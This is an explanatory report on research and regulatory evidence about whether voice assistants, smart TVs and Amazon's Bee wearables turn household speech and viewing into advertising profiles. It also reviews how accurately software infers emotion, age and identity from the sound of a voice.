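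Google also seemed to get worse at labelling people from their speech. In a smaller test in spring 2023, it got four labels right 80% of the time, in about five days. By summer 2024, it got the same four right no more than a quarter of the time and took about 16 days. Google may have started giving speech less weight, or the early result may have been luck, since the test was small. The researchers could not tell, because they were testing a cloud service that could change between experiments.

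If Google wrongly labels a childless couple as parents, they may see advertisements for nappies, and they are also left with a false record that they didn't create. Google lets customers correct individual labels or switch off a whole category, such as relationships. Amazon doesn't let customers remove a single wrong interest, so their only remedy is to opt out of interest-based advertisements altogether.

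Opting out worked as far as the researchers could observe. They turned off personalisation on Google accounts that already had labels, waited a week and turned it back on. The old labels did not return over the next four weeks. On Amazon, after they opted out and deleted the account's advertising data, they saw generic advertisements instead of personal ones. Neither test shows whether the company deleted the requests behind the labels. Customers can swipe past sponsored items on Echo Show displays but can't turn them off, according to Amazon's *Manage Ads and Other Suggested Content on Your Echo Devices*.

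### Words, tone and background talk

The Alexa and "Echoes of Privacy" experiments tested what people ask for, not how they sound. Iqbal and colleagues used a synthetic voice, and Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues used the same researcher's voice for every persona so that differences between voices would not affect the labels. Neither team played dinner-table conversation to a smart speaker and looked for labels afterwards. Their results therefore neither support nor refute the belief that a company builds advertising profiles from tone of voice or overheard talk.

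In *From Speech to Data*, Ma and Chen (2024) tried to test whether a speaker's voice affects Google's advertising profiles. They used a program to browse the web as different personas until Google had labelled each account. They then stopped browsing and gave a Google Nest Mini neutral commands, such as setting and cancelling a timer, in a synthetic voice of the opposite sex to the one Google had inferred. After about 50 commands, one account's income label rose from "moderately high" to "high" and its education label from a high school diploma to a bachelor's degree. In some cases, five of Google's eight categories changed. They concluded that Google uses voice recordings for profiling.

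That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A contrasting voice should change the gender label first, but on established accounts that label didn't change. The researchers also don't report a comparison account that browsed and then stayed silent, so the new labels could be delayed results of the browsing. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues found that labels from web searches sometimes took several days to appear.

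Some of the changes may have occurred without any user activity. In another test, Ma and Chen gave ten revealing commands to a new account, which then acquired labels for home ownership, a large employer and no children. Almost all of the unused Google accounts in the other study acquired exactly those three labels.

On the same account, a female voice gave commands that portrayed a married man working in finance. Google labelled the account female, married and in finance. It could have inferred the marital status and occupation from the commands, but the gender matched the voice. This is weak evidence, and Ma and Chen warn that a few profiles and three speakers may not represent other users. The test would be worth repeating with dozens of accounts given identical commands, half in a female voice and half in a male one.

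### What a television sends

Television makers can learn about a household more directly through automatic content recognition, which identifies what a television is showing. The set captures frames from the screen, and sometimes the programme's audio, and reduces them to a fingerprint, a short code that represents that piece of content. It sends the fingerprint to a server, which looks for a match in a library of known films, broadcasts and advertisements. Similar acoustic fingerprints stop Alexa advertisements from waking Echo speakers, but television makers use the technique to record what people watch.

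*Watching TV with the Second-Party* (Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues, 2024) measured this on Samsung and LG televisions in Britain and California. The "second party" is the television maker, as opposed to the outside trackers that streaming apps may contain. The researchers ran hour-long sessions of broadcast television, streaming, screen casting from a phone or laptop, and use of a laptop or games console connected by HDMI. They repeated the sessions with the tracking options on and off, and with users logged in and out.

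According to LG's documentation, its televisions capture a frame every 10 milliseconds. The LG television contacted the recognition server every 15 seconds, so it probably sent the fingerprints in batches. Samsung's documentation says its televisions capture a frame every 500 milliseconds, and the Samsung television contacted its server about once a minute.

The sets sent the most data when showing broadcast television or being used as a screen for another device. In a British session, the LG television exchanged about 4,760 kilobytes with the recognition server during an hour of broadcast television and about 4,300 over HDMI, compared with about 265 while showing its home page. Connecting a laptop to a television therefore doesn't stop the television's maker from seeing what is on the screen. A family's spreadsheet or holiday photographs shouldn't match anything in the library, but the set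 may well fingerprint them anyway.

When Netflix and YouTube ran in the television's own apps, traffic fell to roughly the level of an idle set. The researchers think copyright concerns or agreements with the streaming companies may explain this. Recognition seemed to be active on the makers' free, ad-supported streaming channels, Samsung TV Plus and LG Channels, in the United States but not in Britain.

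Logging out made no material difference. The researchers suspect that the companies track the television through its advertising ID or internet address, which would let them keep a viewing record without an account. Contact with the recognition servers stopped completely after the researchers opted out by changing all the advertising and tracking settings, including the one for "viewing information". Viewers have to find these settings first, and the researchers changed 11 on the LG and six on the Samsung. They describe tracking as the default choice during setup.

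This evidence has two gaps. Because the traffic was encrypted, Anselmi and colleagues identified recognition servers partly by the letters "acr" in their names, and inferred what the televisions were sending from the timing and volume of the traffic. They also didn't test whether viewing changed the advertisements people saw. The evidence for that link comes from both companies' advertising businesses, which describe sorting viewers into audiences for advertisers. US regulators had already sued another maker, Vizio, over its recognition system in 2017.

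According to Amazon's *Privacy Settings FAQs for Fire TV Products*, turning off the use of device usage data stops Amazon from using that data for customised marketing offers. The setting doesn't stop Amazon from using other data for interest-based advertisements, which have their own setting, or from processing data about what people do in services such as Prime Video.

Television viewing data doesn't come from a microphone, but it may reveal as much as speech does. For example, someone who turns on the television at 3 a.m. every day probably isn't sleeping well.

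### Alexa+ and Gemini for Home

Nobody seems to have published an audit of whether Alexa+ or Gemini for Home builds advertising profiles. The experiments above tested older assistants, which the companies are now replacing. According to EMARKETER's *Google’s Gemini for Home takes aim at Alexa*, Google planned to start replacing Google Assistant on its home speakers and displays in October 2025. The old Alexa appeared to ignore general questions when building advertising profiles in 2024, but we can't assume that Alexa+ does the same.

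*Balancing Usability and Compliance in AI Smart Devices* (2026), the most closely related recent study of home assistants, examines privacy controls and compliance with Canadian law in Google Home, Alexa and Siri, but not advertising profiles. Its participants consistently found turning off the voice recording history the hardest of the four tasks they tried.

Audits of similar software on the web give some idea of what to look for in home devices. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbot websites and recorded the traffic. Seventeen of the sites shared information with at least one other company, and three sent readable pieces of the conversation to a Microsoft analytics service. Private chat modes substantially reduced the sharing. The study shows where data went in a single session, but not whether anyone used it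 to target advertisements.

Google's Gemini was one of the three chatbots that contacted no outside companies, but it sent Google Analytics the page title, which contained words from the prompt. Monitoring a home speaker's traffic at the router would also miss advertising use within a company. Amazon and Google each run both an assistant and an advertising business, so either could use a request in its own advertising without sending it to anyone else.

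Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested ten AI assistants that people add to a web browser. They gave the assistants clues about a user's location, age, gender, wealth and interests, then checked whether the assistants picked up the clues and used them in their answers. Four did so for all five attributes, even when the later question came in a different context from the clue. Two others showed no strong signs of profiling.

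This approach may suit the new home assistants better than requesting interest labels. An assistant that can draw on past conversations could recommend a mattress to someone who sleeps badly, even without a "poor sleep" label in an advertising file. To detect that, researchers would need to mention insomnia to one Alexa+ account but not to an otherwise identical one, then ask both the same question about bedding several weeks later.

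## Does any product use talk at home to recommend purchases?

The experiments with Alexa and Google Assistant tested what happens to spoken requests, but people who complain that a device overheard them and then tried to sell them something usually mean ordinary conversation. One company falsely claimed to sell advertising based on such conversation, and another now openly offers to turn it into shopping suggestions.

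### The Active Listening pitch

Cox Media Group, an Atlanta-based radio and television broadcaster, began selling a service called Active Listening to small businesses in 2023. The company told them that smart devices overheard people's conversations and that AI could identify in real time who was about to buy something.

PPC Land (2026), a trade publication about online advertising, quotes the sales material. Cox promised on its website that "every casual conversation between two consumers" would become a tool for finding customers. Employees told prospective buyers that the service drew on 570 sources of data, including Alexa, Google, Samsung and the restaurant-booking service OpenTable, and that voice made up 40% to 50% of the behaviour it processed. The pitch included the line "Where do you want us to listen?", and a business could buy exclusive rights to an area 10 or 20 miles in radius.

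The US Federal Trade Commission, or FTC, which polices deceptive business practices, alleged that the service used no voice data. Instead, it said, Cox and two smaller marketing firms, MindSift and 1010 Digital Works, were reselling lists of e-mail addresses from data brokers at a large markup. A business that paid to reach people within ten miles of Orlando, Florida, would get e-mail addresses for people all over the country.

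Buyers had little chance of noticing that the service wasn't listening to anyone. According to the sales material, it would match people's behaviour to their e-mail addresses and produce a list that an advertiser could upload to Facebook or Google. Advertisers can also upload an ordinary data broker's list, so a fake listening service would have delivered much the same file as a real one.

On 21 May 2026 the FTC announced settlements totalling $930,000, with Cox paying $880,000 and the other two firms $25,000 each. It finalized them in August, according to The Desk's *FTC finalizes settlement with Cox Media over AI-based advertising product* (2026). The money is for Cox's customers, because the case was about deceiving small businesses, not spying on the public. Cox admitted no wrongdoing. It said its local marketing team had relied on a supplier's materials and quickly withdrawn them. The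 FTC added that if the service had worked as advertised, using people's speech without adequate consent would itself have broken the law.

The software developer Willison (2026), in *FTC to Require Cox Media Group, Two Other Firms to Pay*, thinks "active listening" began as a fancy name for the way advertisers already target people, and that the sales team then got carried away with the metaphor. That may explain how the pitch started, but it doesn't explain why, according to the complaints, MindSift wrote replies for Cox to send to customers who doubted that the service was legal. The replies assured those customers that people agree to microphone access when they accept an app's terms.

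After the case, Cox's pitch can no longer be read as a confession from inside the advertising industry. The case was not an audit of the device makers named in the pitch, but the FTC did say that none of the three firms received any voice data from smart devices.

### Why people feel overheard

People believed their phones were eavesdropping on them long before Cox tried to sell the idea. The best-known test is *Panoptispy* (2018), in which Pan, Ren and colleagues studied 17,260 Android apps. They inspected the apps' code for ways to use the camera and microphone, ran many of them automatically and searched the network traffic for sound, pictures and video. They found no app that secretly recorded sound and sent it out, but some apps sent out images of the screen, including a food-delivery app that sent video of its users' activity to an analytics company.

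Their method could have missed some kinds of eavesdropping. A program operated the apps instead of a person, and the tests might not have caught an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. Phones and speech recognition have also changed a good deal since 2018.

The mobile security company Wandera ran a smaller but more direct test in 2019. It played pet food commercials near an iPhone and a Samsung phone for half an hour a day over three days, and kept identical phones in a silent room. No pet food advertisements followed. Three days may have been too short, because interest labels appeared slowly in the Alexa experiments.

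TechRadar's *If you felt like Amazon could eavesdrop on you before* attributes the persistent feeling that phones are listening mainly to coincidence, forgotten searches and not knowing what permissions an app has.

Advertisements can match a conversation by coincidence more often than one might expect. Suppose, as an invented example, that all advertisements fall into 1,000 product categories. A couple mention ten of these categories in a day and see 50 advertisements chosen at random. Each advertisement has a 1% chance of matching something they said, so they should see a match about every two days. They will probably remember the match and forget the other 99 advertisements they saw in that time.

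Real advertisements are targeted, so they are more likely than random ones to match a conversation. The events people talk about tend to leave records elsewhere. For example, a couple about to move house talk about sofas, and one of them has also looked up removal firms. An advertiser can use that search to show them a sofa advertisement without recording the conversation. Sometimes a person half-notices the advertisement first, brings up sofas at dinner, and is startled to see it again the next day.

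Someone who sees an ad for an office chair after complaining about their back can't tell from the ad why they were shown it. They may also have asked a voice assistant about back pain and forgotten, and Amazon says it uses such conversations in its shop.

### What Alexa remembers in the shop

In May 2026 Amazon combined Alexa+ with Rufus, the assistant in its online shop, to create Alexa for Shopping. It is available to US customers in the shopping app, on the website and on Echo Show displays. Amazon says that what "you share with Alexa on your Echo" and other devices "informs your shopping experience on Amazon". Information also flows from the shop to the speaker. Amazon's *About Alexa for Shopping* also lists the Alexa app, Fire tablets and Fire TV as part of this shared memory.

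In one of Amazon's examples, a parent brainstorms for a school science fair with Alexa on an Echo and settles on a homemade volcano. The next day the parent asks the shopping app to suggest supplies for the project "that we talked about". The parent knows that Alexa remembers the conversation and relies on that.

In another example, which involves more inference, a customer asks an Echo Show about the best detergent pods for a Bosch dishwasher. Later the dishwasher breaks down, and the customer types only an error code into the shopping app. Alexa has the make from the earlier question, though nobody asked it to remember that. In Amazon's account, Alexa suggests a reset that fixes the dishwasher, and the customer buys nothing. The same stored information would be just as useful for recommending a new dishwasher.

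A question the woman who wakes at three asks her kitchen speaker might therefore affect which pillows she sees in the shop. This is a reasonable reading of Amazon's description, though none of its examples involve health. Amazon advises customers not to share sensitive personal data with Alexa if they don't want the company to use it, but that is hard to follow when people ask Alexa about their health.

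Alexa keeps this memory separately for each profile. If it mistakes the woman for her husband, her question could shape his recommendations instead of hers.

Customers have more control over this memory than over Amazon's interest labels. They can review their conversations on the Alexa history page, and they can see and edit the personal details that shape their recommendations on Amazon's About You page. They can also ask Alexa, "What do you know about me?"

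All of Amazon's examples start with someone talking to Alexa, and none involves people talking to each other. But if Alexa activates by mistake and the cloud check doesn't catch it, the system may treat a stray remark as a request. Nobody seems to have tested whether such remarks end up in Alexa's shopping memory.

### Advertisements in the conversation

Recommendations and advertisements can sound alike when the same voice delivers both, but a brand has paid for the advertisement. Amazon Ads says that existing sponsored campaigns can automatically appear in conversations with Alexa for Shopping. It also automatically enrols advertisers with such campaigns in Alexa+ Conversational Ads, which run on Alexa devices when relevant to what the customer is discussing. A company that paid for a place in Amazon's search results may therefore have its ads run on a device in someone's home without having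 planned it.

Amazon has published little about how well these advertisements work. Nearly 20% of shoppers who interact with one of its AI-written conversation prompts continue the conversation about that brand. The figure excludes shoppers who ignored the prompt.

Alexa's memory can shape a sponsored offer once a customer has opened it, as in Amazon's pizza example, but it is unclear whether memory also helps decide which sponsor the customer hears from. Amazon Ads tells advertisers that it uses signals from shopping, browsing and purchasing, and that its conversational advertisements respond to what customers are asking at that moment. It doesn't mention remembered conversations.

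Amazon reports that when customers explore products with Alexa+, they make three times more purchases on the device than with the old Alexa. This isn't good evidence that Alexa+ is more persuasive, because the old Alexa was a clumsy way to shop and better answers alone could explain the increase. Some people may also now be buying through a speaker what they used to buy on their phones.

### Bee turns conversation into recommendations

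Unlike Alexa, Amazon's Bee recorders work on what people say to each other. Amazon bought Bee, the company that makes them, in 2025. On 15 October 2026 Amazon (2026) announced two new models: Bee Frontier, a wristband that can also clip to clothing, and Bee Eclipse, a card that attaches magnetically to the back of a phone. They cost $74.99 and $99.99, according to CBS News' *Amazon launches new "personal AI" devices that can listen to your conversations* (2026). Only the Frontier went on sale immediately, according to Rao's *Amazon's new AI note-taking hardware debuts with a wearable option* (2026).

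Neither model is a fixed home device. A Bee travels with its owner and picks up household talk only if the owner brings it home and leaves it on. Several of Amazon's examples are set in meetings, restaurants and open offices, but one is about remembering to buy "the dish soap you said you'd buy".

If the owner has connected Bee to Amazon.com, it can pick out items they mention and show matching products on Amazon's homepage and in Bee's own apps. The owner presses a button to start recording, and a light comes on. Bee turns the sound into text in real time and deletes the audio. It also uses the text to produce summaries, reminders and suggested tasks.

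Bishop (2026), in *Amazon’s new AI devices can listen to conversations*, reports that customers have to opt in to this feature and subscribe to Bee Pro. The subscription costs $11.99 a month or $99 a year, after 30 free days. The free version, Bee Basic, summarises conversations and stores them for 14 days, but it doesn't provide transcripts or the connection to Amazon's shop. Bee Pro has unlimited storage, so customers who can get recommendations from their conversations may also have their records kept longest.

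Most subscribers presumably pay the monthly fee for features other than product recommendations, such as transcripts and links to their e-mail and calendar. Still, someone who keeps forgetting to buy dish soap may be glad of the reminder.

### What remains after the audio is gone

Deleting the audio protects a household because nobody can replay a family argument or analyse its tone later. But for recommending products, a written record of someone saying "We're out of dish soap" is just as useful to a shop as the recording.

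The text can also reveal much more than what someone plans to buy. In an earlier post about Bee, Amazon says the device can identify trends in how its owner is feeling and "shifts in your relationships". Customers can delete their transcripts and summaries at any time. Amazon says nobody else can open them, "not even Amazon or Bee", unless the customer chooses to share the data.

Amazon calls the system behind this promise Bee Private Compute and says it encrypts transcripts, summaries and to-dos with keys that only the customer controls. *Privacy-Preserving Intelligence* (Korshakov, 2026), a talk by one of Bee's founding engineers, describes the design. The customer's device manages the keys. Bee runs its AI models itself on Amazon cloud servers instead of sending conversations to an outside AI company. Each server has to prove which software it is running, a check known as attestation,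 and a public log lets outsiders verify the record. If this works as described, an Amazon employee couldn't simply browse customers' conversations.

Some information from the conversation almost certainly has to leave the encrypted record before the shop can show someone a pillow on their Amazon homepage. This needn't break Amazon's promise, which makes an exception for data that customers choose to share. But if the customer then clicks on the pillow, Amazon also has an ordinary shopping record, which may outlast the transcript.

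It is less clear whether any of this information could reach advertisers. Bee's website now links to Amazon's *Privacy Notice* (2026), which covers Amazon's services in general and lists interest-based advertising among its uses of personal information. The notice is too broad to show that Amazon uses Bee conversations for advertising, and the encryption should prevent Amazon from using the transcripts without the customer's agreement. BGR's *Amazon's AI 'Bee' Gadget Sounds Like A Privacy Nightmare* describes an older privacy notice, in which Bee said it had not sold personal information in the year to September 2025 but had shared limited data with advertisers. That data may not have included anything from conversations.

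### Everyone else at the table

Suppose the husband wears a Bee at breakfast and his wife says, "I was awake half the night again. We need a new mattress." Bee can add both sentences to his transcript, and mattresses may then appear on his Amazon homepage. The first sentence alone might not have this effect, because it names no product and Amazon says the feature works on items that people mention.

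A bystander who wants their words deleted has to ask the person who bought the device, pressed the button and opted in. Dotson (2026), in *Amazon debuts two new AI wearable devices that can listen to conversations*, reports that privacy advocates object to this arrangement because giving the buyer control doesn't necessarily give bystanders any.

Amazon's safeguards depend largely on the wearer. Each time a recording starts, Bee prompts its owner to get permission from the other people on the call, and a light shows when it is on. *Amazon's new Bee AI devices have a bystander problem* (Bishop, 2026) reports criticism from Jeff Williams, a former security engineer at Amazon's cloud business, that the prompt and the light reach the wearer and not the people around them. BGR also notes that a light on someone's wrist is easy to miss. Owners can set Bee to switch off after a period without sound,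 such as five or 15 minutes, but this would rarely switch it off during a family breakfast.

Bystanders get some benefit from the deletion of audio, since their voices don't remain on file. Guests can also ask the owner to turn Bee off, but only if they notice the light.

### From a false claim to a real product

Bee has weakened a traditional argument against the belief in secret listening, that constant recording would quickly drain a device's battery. Amazon advertises up to seven days of battery life for the Frontier, which does with its owner's permission much of what Cox only pretended to do. This is not evidence that other companies do the same thing secretly. But people who doubt the eavesdropping story can no longer argue that the technology is impractical, so they have to rely on what researchers and regulators find.

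Amazon therefore uses some talk at home to recommend purchases, including requests to Alexa and, for Bee owners who choose it, conversations between people. None of the three cases is evidence that ordinary smart speakers use conversation that isn't addressed to them for this purpose. Almost all the details about Alexa for Shopping and Bee come from Amazon, and independent researchers have not yet checked most of them.

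These cases also don't show that using people's conversations makes them buy more. A Bee owner who buys dish soap after seeing it on Amazon's homepage might have bought it anyway. To measure the effect, Amazon would have to turn the recommendations on for a random half of the Bee owners who opted in and compare what the two groups bought.

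## What can software infer from the sound of a voice?

A voice carries information that a transcript leaves out. When the woman at breakfast mentions her bad night, her voice might also show that she is exhausted or that she blames her husband's snoring. A stranger who heard it could guess her sex and rough age.

Speech emotion recognition is the detection of a speaker's emotions from recorded speech. Many voice assistants cannot do this because one program transcribes the speech and a language model then works from the text alone. Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026), in *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, note that such a system cannot act on tone of voice, since transcription removes it before any decision. Newer "voice-native" models process the sound itself, so they could use both the words and the tone.

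### From a recording to a label

Speech emotion recognition starts with people rating the emotion in recordings. The main English collection, MSP-Podcast, contains clips of about 3 to 11 seconds from podcasts, and at least five people rate each one. Each rater chooses a category, such as anger, contempt or neutral. They also give scores from 1 to 7 for arousal (how agitated the speaker sounds), valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the emotion seems) and dominance (how much in control the speaker seems).

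These raters often disagree. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* (2022) reports their agreement on categories as 0.23, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Developing a Top-tier Framework in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge for Categorized Emotion Prediction* (Feng, Lertpetchpun and colleagues, 2025) used a version of the collection in which about 19% of the training clips had no agreed emotion. Many developers discard such clips. Feng and colleagues instead trained their system on the spread of votes, so a clip that three people called sad and two called angry would count as 60% sad and 40% angry.

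Software then turns each clip into numbers. Older systems measure features such as pitch and the energy in different frequency bands. Newer ones pass the clip through a large model already trained on a great deal of speech, such as OpenAI's Whisper (680,000 hours of audio). The model produces a long list of numbers for each moment of the clip. This learned representation reflects the sound and, to some extent, the words.

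Finally, a classifier, usually a small neural network, averages the numbers over the whole clip. It gives a probability for each emotion, or an estimate of arousal, valence and dominance. Feng and colleagues also gave their classifier a representation of the transcript, which improved its results.

A developer can instead ask a speech-language model, roughly a chatbot that accepts audio, which emotion a clip expresses. This takes much less work, but the answer depends heavily on how the developer words the question. *VoxEmo* (Zhang, Chou and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models, with five prompts each, on 35 collections of emotional speech in 15 languages. With Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, scores for the best and worst prompts differed by more than 20 points out of 100 on 11 of the collections. Without further training, neither model matched conventional classifiers on any of the 30 collections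 that allowed a comparison.

### What the scores mean

Ordinary accuracy can mislead because most speech is fairly neutral. In a set of 90 neutral clips and 10 angry ones, a program that labels every clip neutral is 90% accurate. Unweighted accuracy is the average of the accuracy rates for each emotion. This program labels 100% of the neutral clips correctly and 0% of the angry ones, so its unweighted accuracy is 50%.

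Macro-F1 also gives every emotion equal weight, but it penalises false alarms as well as misses. For each emotion, it combines the share of cases the program finds with the share of its labels for that emotion that are correct.

For arousal and valence, researchers compare two sets of numbers, the program's estimates and the raters' average scores. They mostly use the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC:

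CCC = 2·r·s₁·s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + (m₁ − m₂)²)

Here r is the ordinary correlation between the two sets, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations (how widely each set spreads) and m₁ and m₂ are their averages. A CCC of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Unlike ordinary correlation, the CCC is lower when estimates are off by a constant amount. If a program's estimates are always exactly one standard deviation higher than the raters' scores, the correlation is 1 but the CCC is 0.67.

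### Acted and natural speech

Programs do much better on acted speech than on natural speech. After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2-Audio further on each collection of recordings, its macro-F1 averaged 66 out of 100 on acted speech and 40 on natural speech. It scored almost 100 on one collection of acted English.

In many collections of acted speech, speakers read the same sentences in one emotion after another, so only the voice indicates the emotion, usually clearly. People at home rarely speak like that, and their words also help show how they feel. When Zhang and colleagues had Qwen2-Audio transcribe each clip before naming the emotion, its score fell on 22 of the 28 acted collections but rose on six of the seven collections of natural speech.

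A public competition in 2025 shows roughly how well specialised systems can recognise emotion in natural speech. Entrants had to sort podcast clips into eight emotions, with 400 test clips for each, and the organisers received more than 150 submissions. Feng and colleagues, one of the top three teams, achieved a macro-F1 score just above 41 out of 100. Random guessing would score about 12.5, so their system did much better than chance but still misclassified many clips. The best score in a similar earlier competition was about 35.

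The best entries used words as well as sound. The organisers' paper, *The Interspeech 2025 Challenge on Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions* (Naini, Goncalves and colleagues, 2025), highlights systems that combine audio models with text models. *ABHINAYA* (Dutta, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes one of them, which came fourth. These scores therefore overstate what the sound of a voice alone reveals. The test also left out clips on which the raters could not agree, whereas a home device would have to deal with whatever people said.

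### Noise, language and the individual speaker

Estimating arousal and valence is a different task from naming an emotion. Lertpetchpun, Feng and colleagues (2025) won the arousal and valence part of the competition with the system described in *Developing a High-performance Framework for Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Conditions Challenge*. Two other teams tested how accurate such estimates remain in harder conditions. In *Modeling speech emotion with label variance and analyzing performance across speakers*, Mitra, Romana and colleagues (2025) at Apple added noise to podcast clips. In *How Language-Independent Are Emotional Attributes?*, Halmai and Gosztolya (2026) applied a system trained on English to Taiwanese Mandarin.

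| Speech and method | Arousal (CCC) | Valence (CCC) |
|---|---|---|
| English podcasts, competition winner (Lertpetchpun and colleagues) | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| English, some noise, learned representation (Mitra and colleagues) | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| English, heavy noise, learned representation (Mitra and colleagues) | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| English, some noise, pitch and frequency bands (Mitra and colleagues) | 0.69 | 0.26 |
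| English, heavy noise, pitch and frequency bands (Mitra and colleagues) | 0.53 | 0.14 |
| Mandarin, 100 hours of Mandarin training (Halmai and Gosztolya) | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| Mandarin, English training plus 10 hours (arousal) or 20 hours (valence) of Mandarin (Halmai and Gosztolya) | 0.55 | 0.27 |

The three teams used different test clips, so small differences between their results mean little. In the Apple test, the learned representation worked well despite noise. Pitch and frequency bands were nearly as good for predicting arousal when there was only some noise, but they were poor for predicting valence. That makes sense, because angry and delighted voices can both be loud and high, and the words often show which emotion it is.

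Added noise is not quite the same as distance, though. Rohit Prasad, then Alexa's chief scientist, told VentureBeat that detecting emotion is hard in "far-field audio", meaning speech that reaches a microphone from across a room. Speech is much easier to analyse when someone talks into a podcast microphone than when they talk over a running tap.

The Mandarin results show that a company doesn't have to start again for each language. A system with 10 or 20 hours of local recordings matched one with 100 hours. But for valence, both reached a CCC of only about 0.27. Halmai and Gosztolya suspect that the underlying speech model had learned mostly from English. *Speech Emotion Recognition Across Languages* (2026) cites earlier research in which a change of language affected human listeners less than it affected classifiers.

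Average scores also hide large differences between people. Mitra and colleagues calculated unweighted accuracy for each speaker across six emotions. Their best system's accuracy was above 75% for only about 5% of the podcast speakers, and above 50% for 39% of them. In a separate set of conversations recorded by Apple, accuracy was above 75% for about 14% of men but only 7% of women. Some of the variation may be due to chance, since a speaker may have only a few clips of some emotions. Still, a system with a respectable average could be wrong most of the time about one member of a household.

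### What voice-native assistants pick up

The systems in these competitions only estimate emotion. General assistants that accept audio can also detect emotion, but so far they make little use of it.

In *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) made four versions of each of 353 spoken tasks, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. They played these to eight models, including two of Google's Gemini models, and asked whether the voice sounded frustrated. When only the voice was frustrated, no model detected the frustration in more than 3.1% of clips. The models did much better when the wording was frustrated, even though the question was about the voice.

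The frustration in the voice was mild but audible. Ten listeners labeled 56% of the frustrated excerpts and 25% of the neutral ones as frustrated, so they were right about 65% of the time. The eight models did no better than chance on the same excerpts, but seven of them detected anger in at least 73% of clips in which actors expressed it strongly.

Luo and colleagues could also examine the inner workings of two of the models. A simple classifier could tell the frustrated version of a task from the neutral one about two-thirds of the time, using numbers from the part of each model that processes sound. The signal was weaker by the time the models produced their answers, and in one of them it had disappeared. The models therefore took in some information about tone but mostly did not use it.

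Bartelds and colleagues found a similar gap with much stronger emotions. They tested four commercial voice systems, from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in simulated phone calls. In one, the system played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone who insisted, while crying, that nothing was wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five attempts. But when the researchers asked the systems directly whether the speaker sounded distressed, three of the four could reliably tell the crying voice from a calm one.

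Instructions helped in some situations. When a frightened caller authorised a bank transfer, the systems almost always approved it. After the researchers told them not to act on the words alone if the voice suggested distress or pressure, three of the four systems referred the transfer to staff in at least four of five attempts. The crying caller fared no better in 19 of 20 attempts.

Today's assistants may therefore notice sobbing but miss the tiredness in a remark over breakfast. That could change, because the information is in the sound and a company could extract it with a separate classifier. The simulated calls and the frustration clips used only synthetic voices, so results with real voices could differ somewhat.

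### Age, sex, identity and health

Software can estimate some facts about a speaker more easily than their mood, because those facts change slowly or not at all. IEEE EMBS, a society of biomedical engineers, describes an early study of real calls to an AT&T customer service line. The software used pitch and a standard set of measurements of the sound spectrum to identify callers' sex with 95% accuracy, approximate age with 70%, emotion with 68% and dialect with 45%.

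General assistants may be worse than older specialised software at inferring things from the sound of a voice. Bartelds and colleagues had older-sounding voices read lines written for a young child, then asked four systems how old the speaker was. OpenAI's system gave a child's age every time. Human listeners guessed ages between 40 and 85.

To recognise a person, software reduces a voice to a list of numbers, called a speaker embedding, and compares it with other embeddings. In the frustration study, which used clean synthetic voices, embeddings of clips in the same voice had an average similarity of 0.93, where 1 is identical, compared with 0.14 for clips in different voices. When Lertpetchpun and colleagues tried a speaker-recognition model on podcast clips from ten people, the embeddings did not fall into clear groups. Alexa's voice ID has an easier task, because it mostly has to distinguish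 between a few members of one household.

It is harder to judge from the evidence here how well software can infer health. Ma and Chen list medical conditions, intoxication and stress among what researchers have tried to infer from voices, but laboratory results may not hold in a home. Some Echo speakers can already detect coughs, which have a distinctive sound, but depression has no such sound. Even a cough may only be a symptom of hay fever.

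### Does a tone of voice reveal a feeling?

All the emotion scores above measure how well software agrees with a label, which may differ from what the speaker felt. The label is the emotion the actor intended to express in most acted collections, and the emotion listeners thought they heard in natural ones. A program with a perfect score on MSP-Podcast would reproduce the judgments of strangers who had listened to a few seconds of speech.

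The best-known objection to inferring feelings from expressions comes from *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), a review of research on faces by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues. They found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But people express the same emotion in different ways, depending on culture and situation, and the same expression can go with different emotions. Someone who scowls may be angry or concentrating.

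The review was about faces, so it doesn't settle the question for voices, but the same problem arises. If the woman's voice is flat at breakfast, she may be unhappy, bored, hoarse or trying not to wake the children. Her husband can probably tell which, because he knows how she usually sounds and what happened the day before. Even people do not find this easy with strangers. *Training speech emotion classifier without categorical annotations* cites an earlier test in which listeners identified four basic emotions in a set of acted conversations only 69% of the time.

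A seller could argue that it doesn't need to know what anyone feels. If people whose voices get a low valence score buy sleep aids slightly more often than others, a shop could profit from that pattern even if half of them were cheerful, because showing an advertisement to the wrong person costs very little. Marketing executives told a researcher writing for The Conversation that they expected to use voice profiling within a decade or so. It appealed to them partly because existing customer profiles are often out of date or mix up several people who share a device.

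This reply is correct but incomplete. Barrett's objection is strongest against a product marketed as detecting how someone feels, and weaker against one that only predicts what they will buy. But the seller still needs evidence that voice correlates with purchases. Voice data must also improve on predictions from the data the shop already has, and a customer's recent search for sleeping pills reveals more than her tone of voice could. If people differ as much in how they express emotion as Barrett and colleagues argue, that variation will weaken any correlation across a large group. Even an accurate prediction would not show that a well-timed message changes what anyone buys.

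### An invented example

A detector could be useful to a seller and still be wrong about most of the people it flags. As an invented example, suppose a company analyses one utterance from each of 10,000 people, 3% of whom are distressed. Its detector flags 75% of the distressed people and 15% of the others.

In a group of 10,000 people, 300 are distressed, and the detector flags 225 of them. It also flags 1,455 of the other 9,700. Of the 1,680 people it flags, only 13% are distressed. The false alarms outnumber the correct ones because so many more people aren't distressed.

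The company could wait for a second alert before acting. If the detector's errors on the two utterances are independent, it will flag about 169 of the distressed people twice (75% of 225) and about 218 of the others (15% of 1,455). Of the people flagged twice, 44% are distressed, but requiring two alerts misses almost half of all the distressed people.

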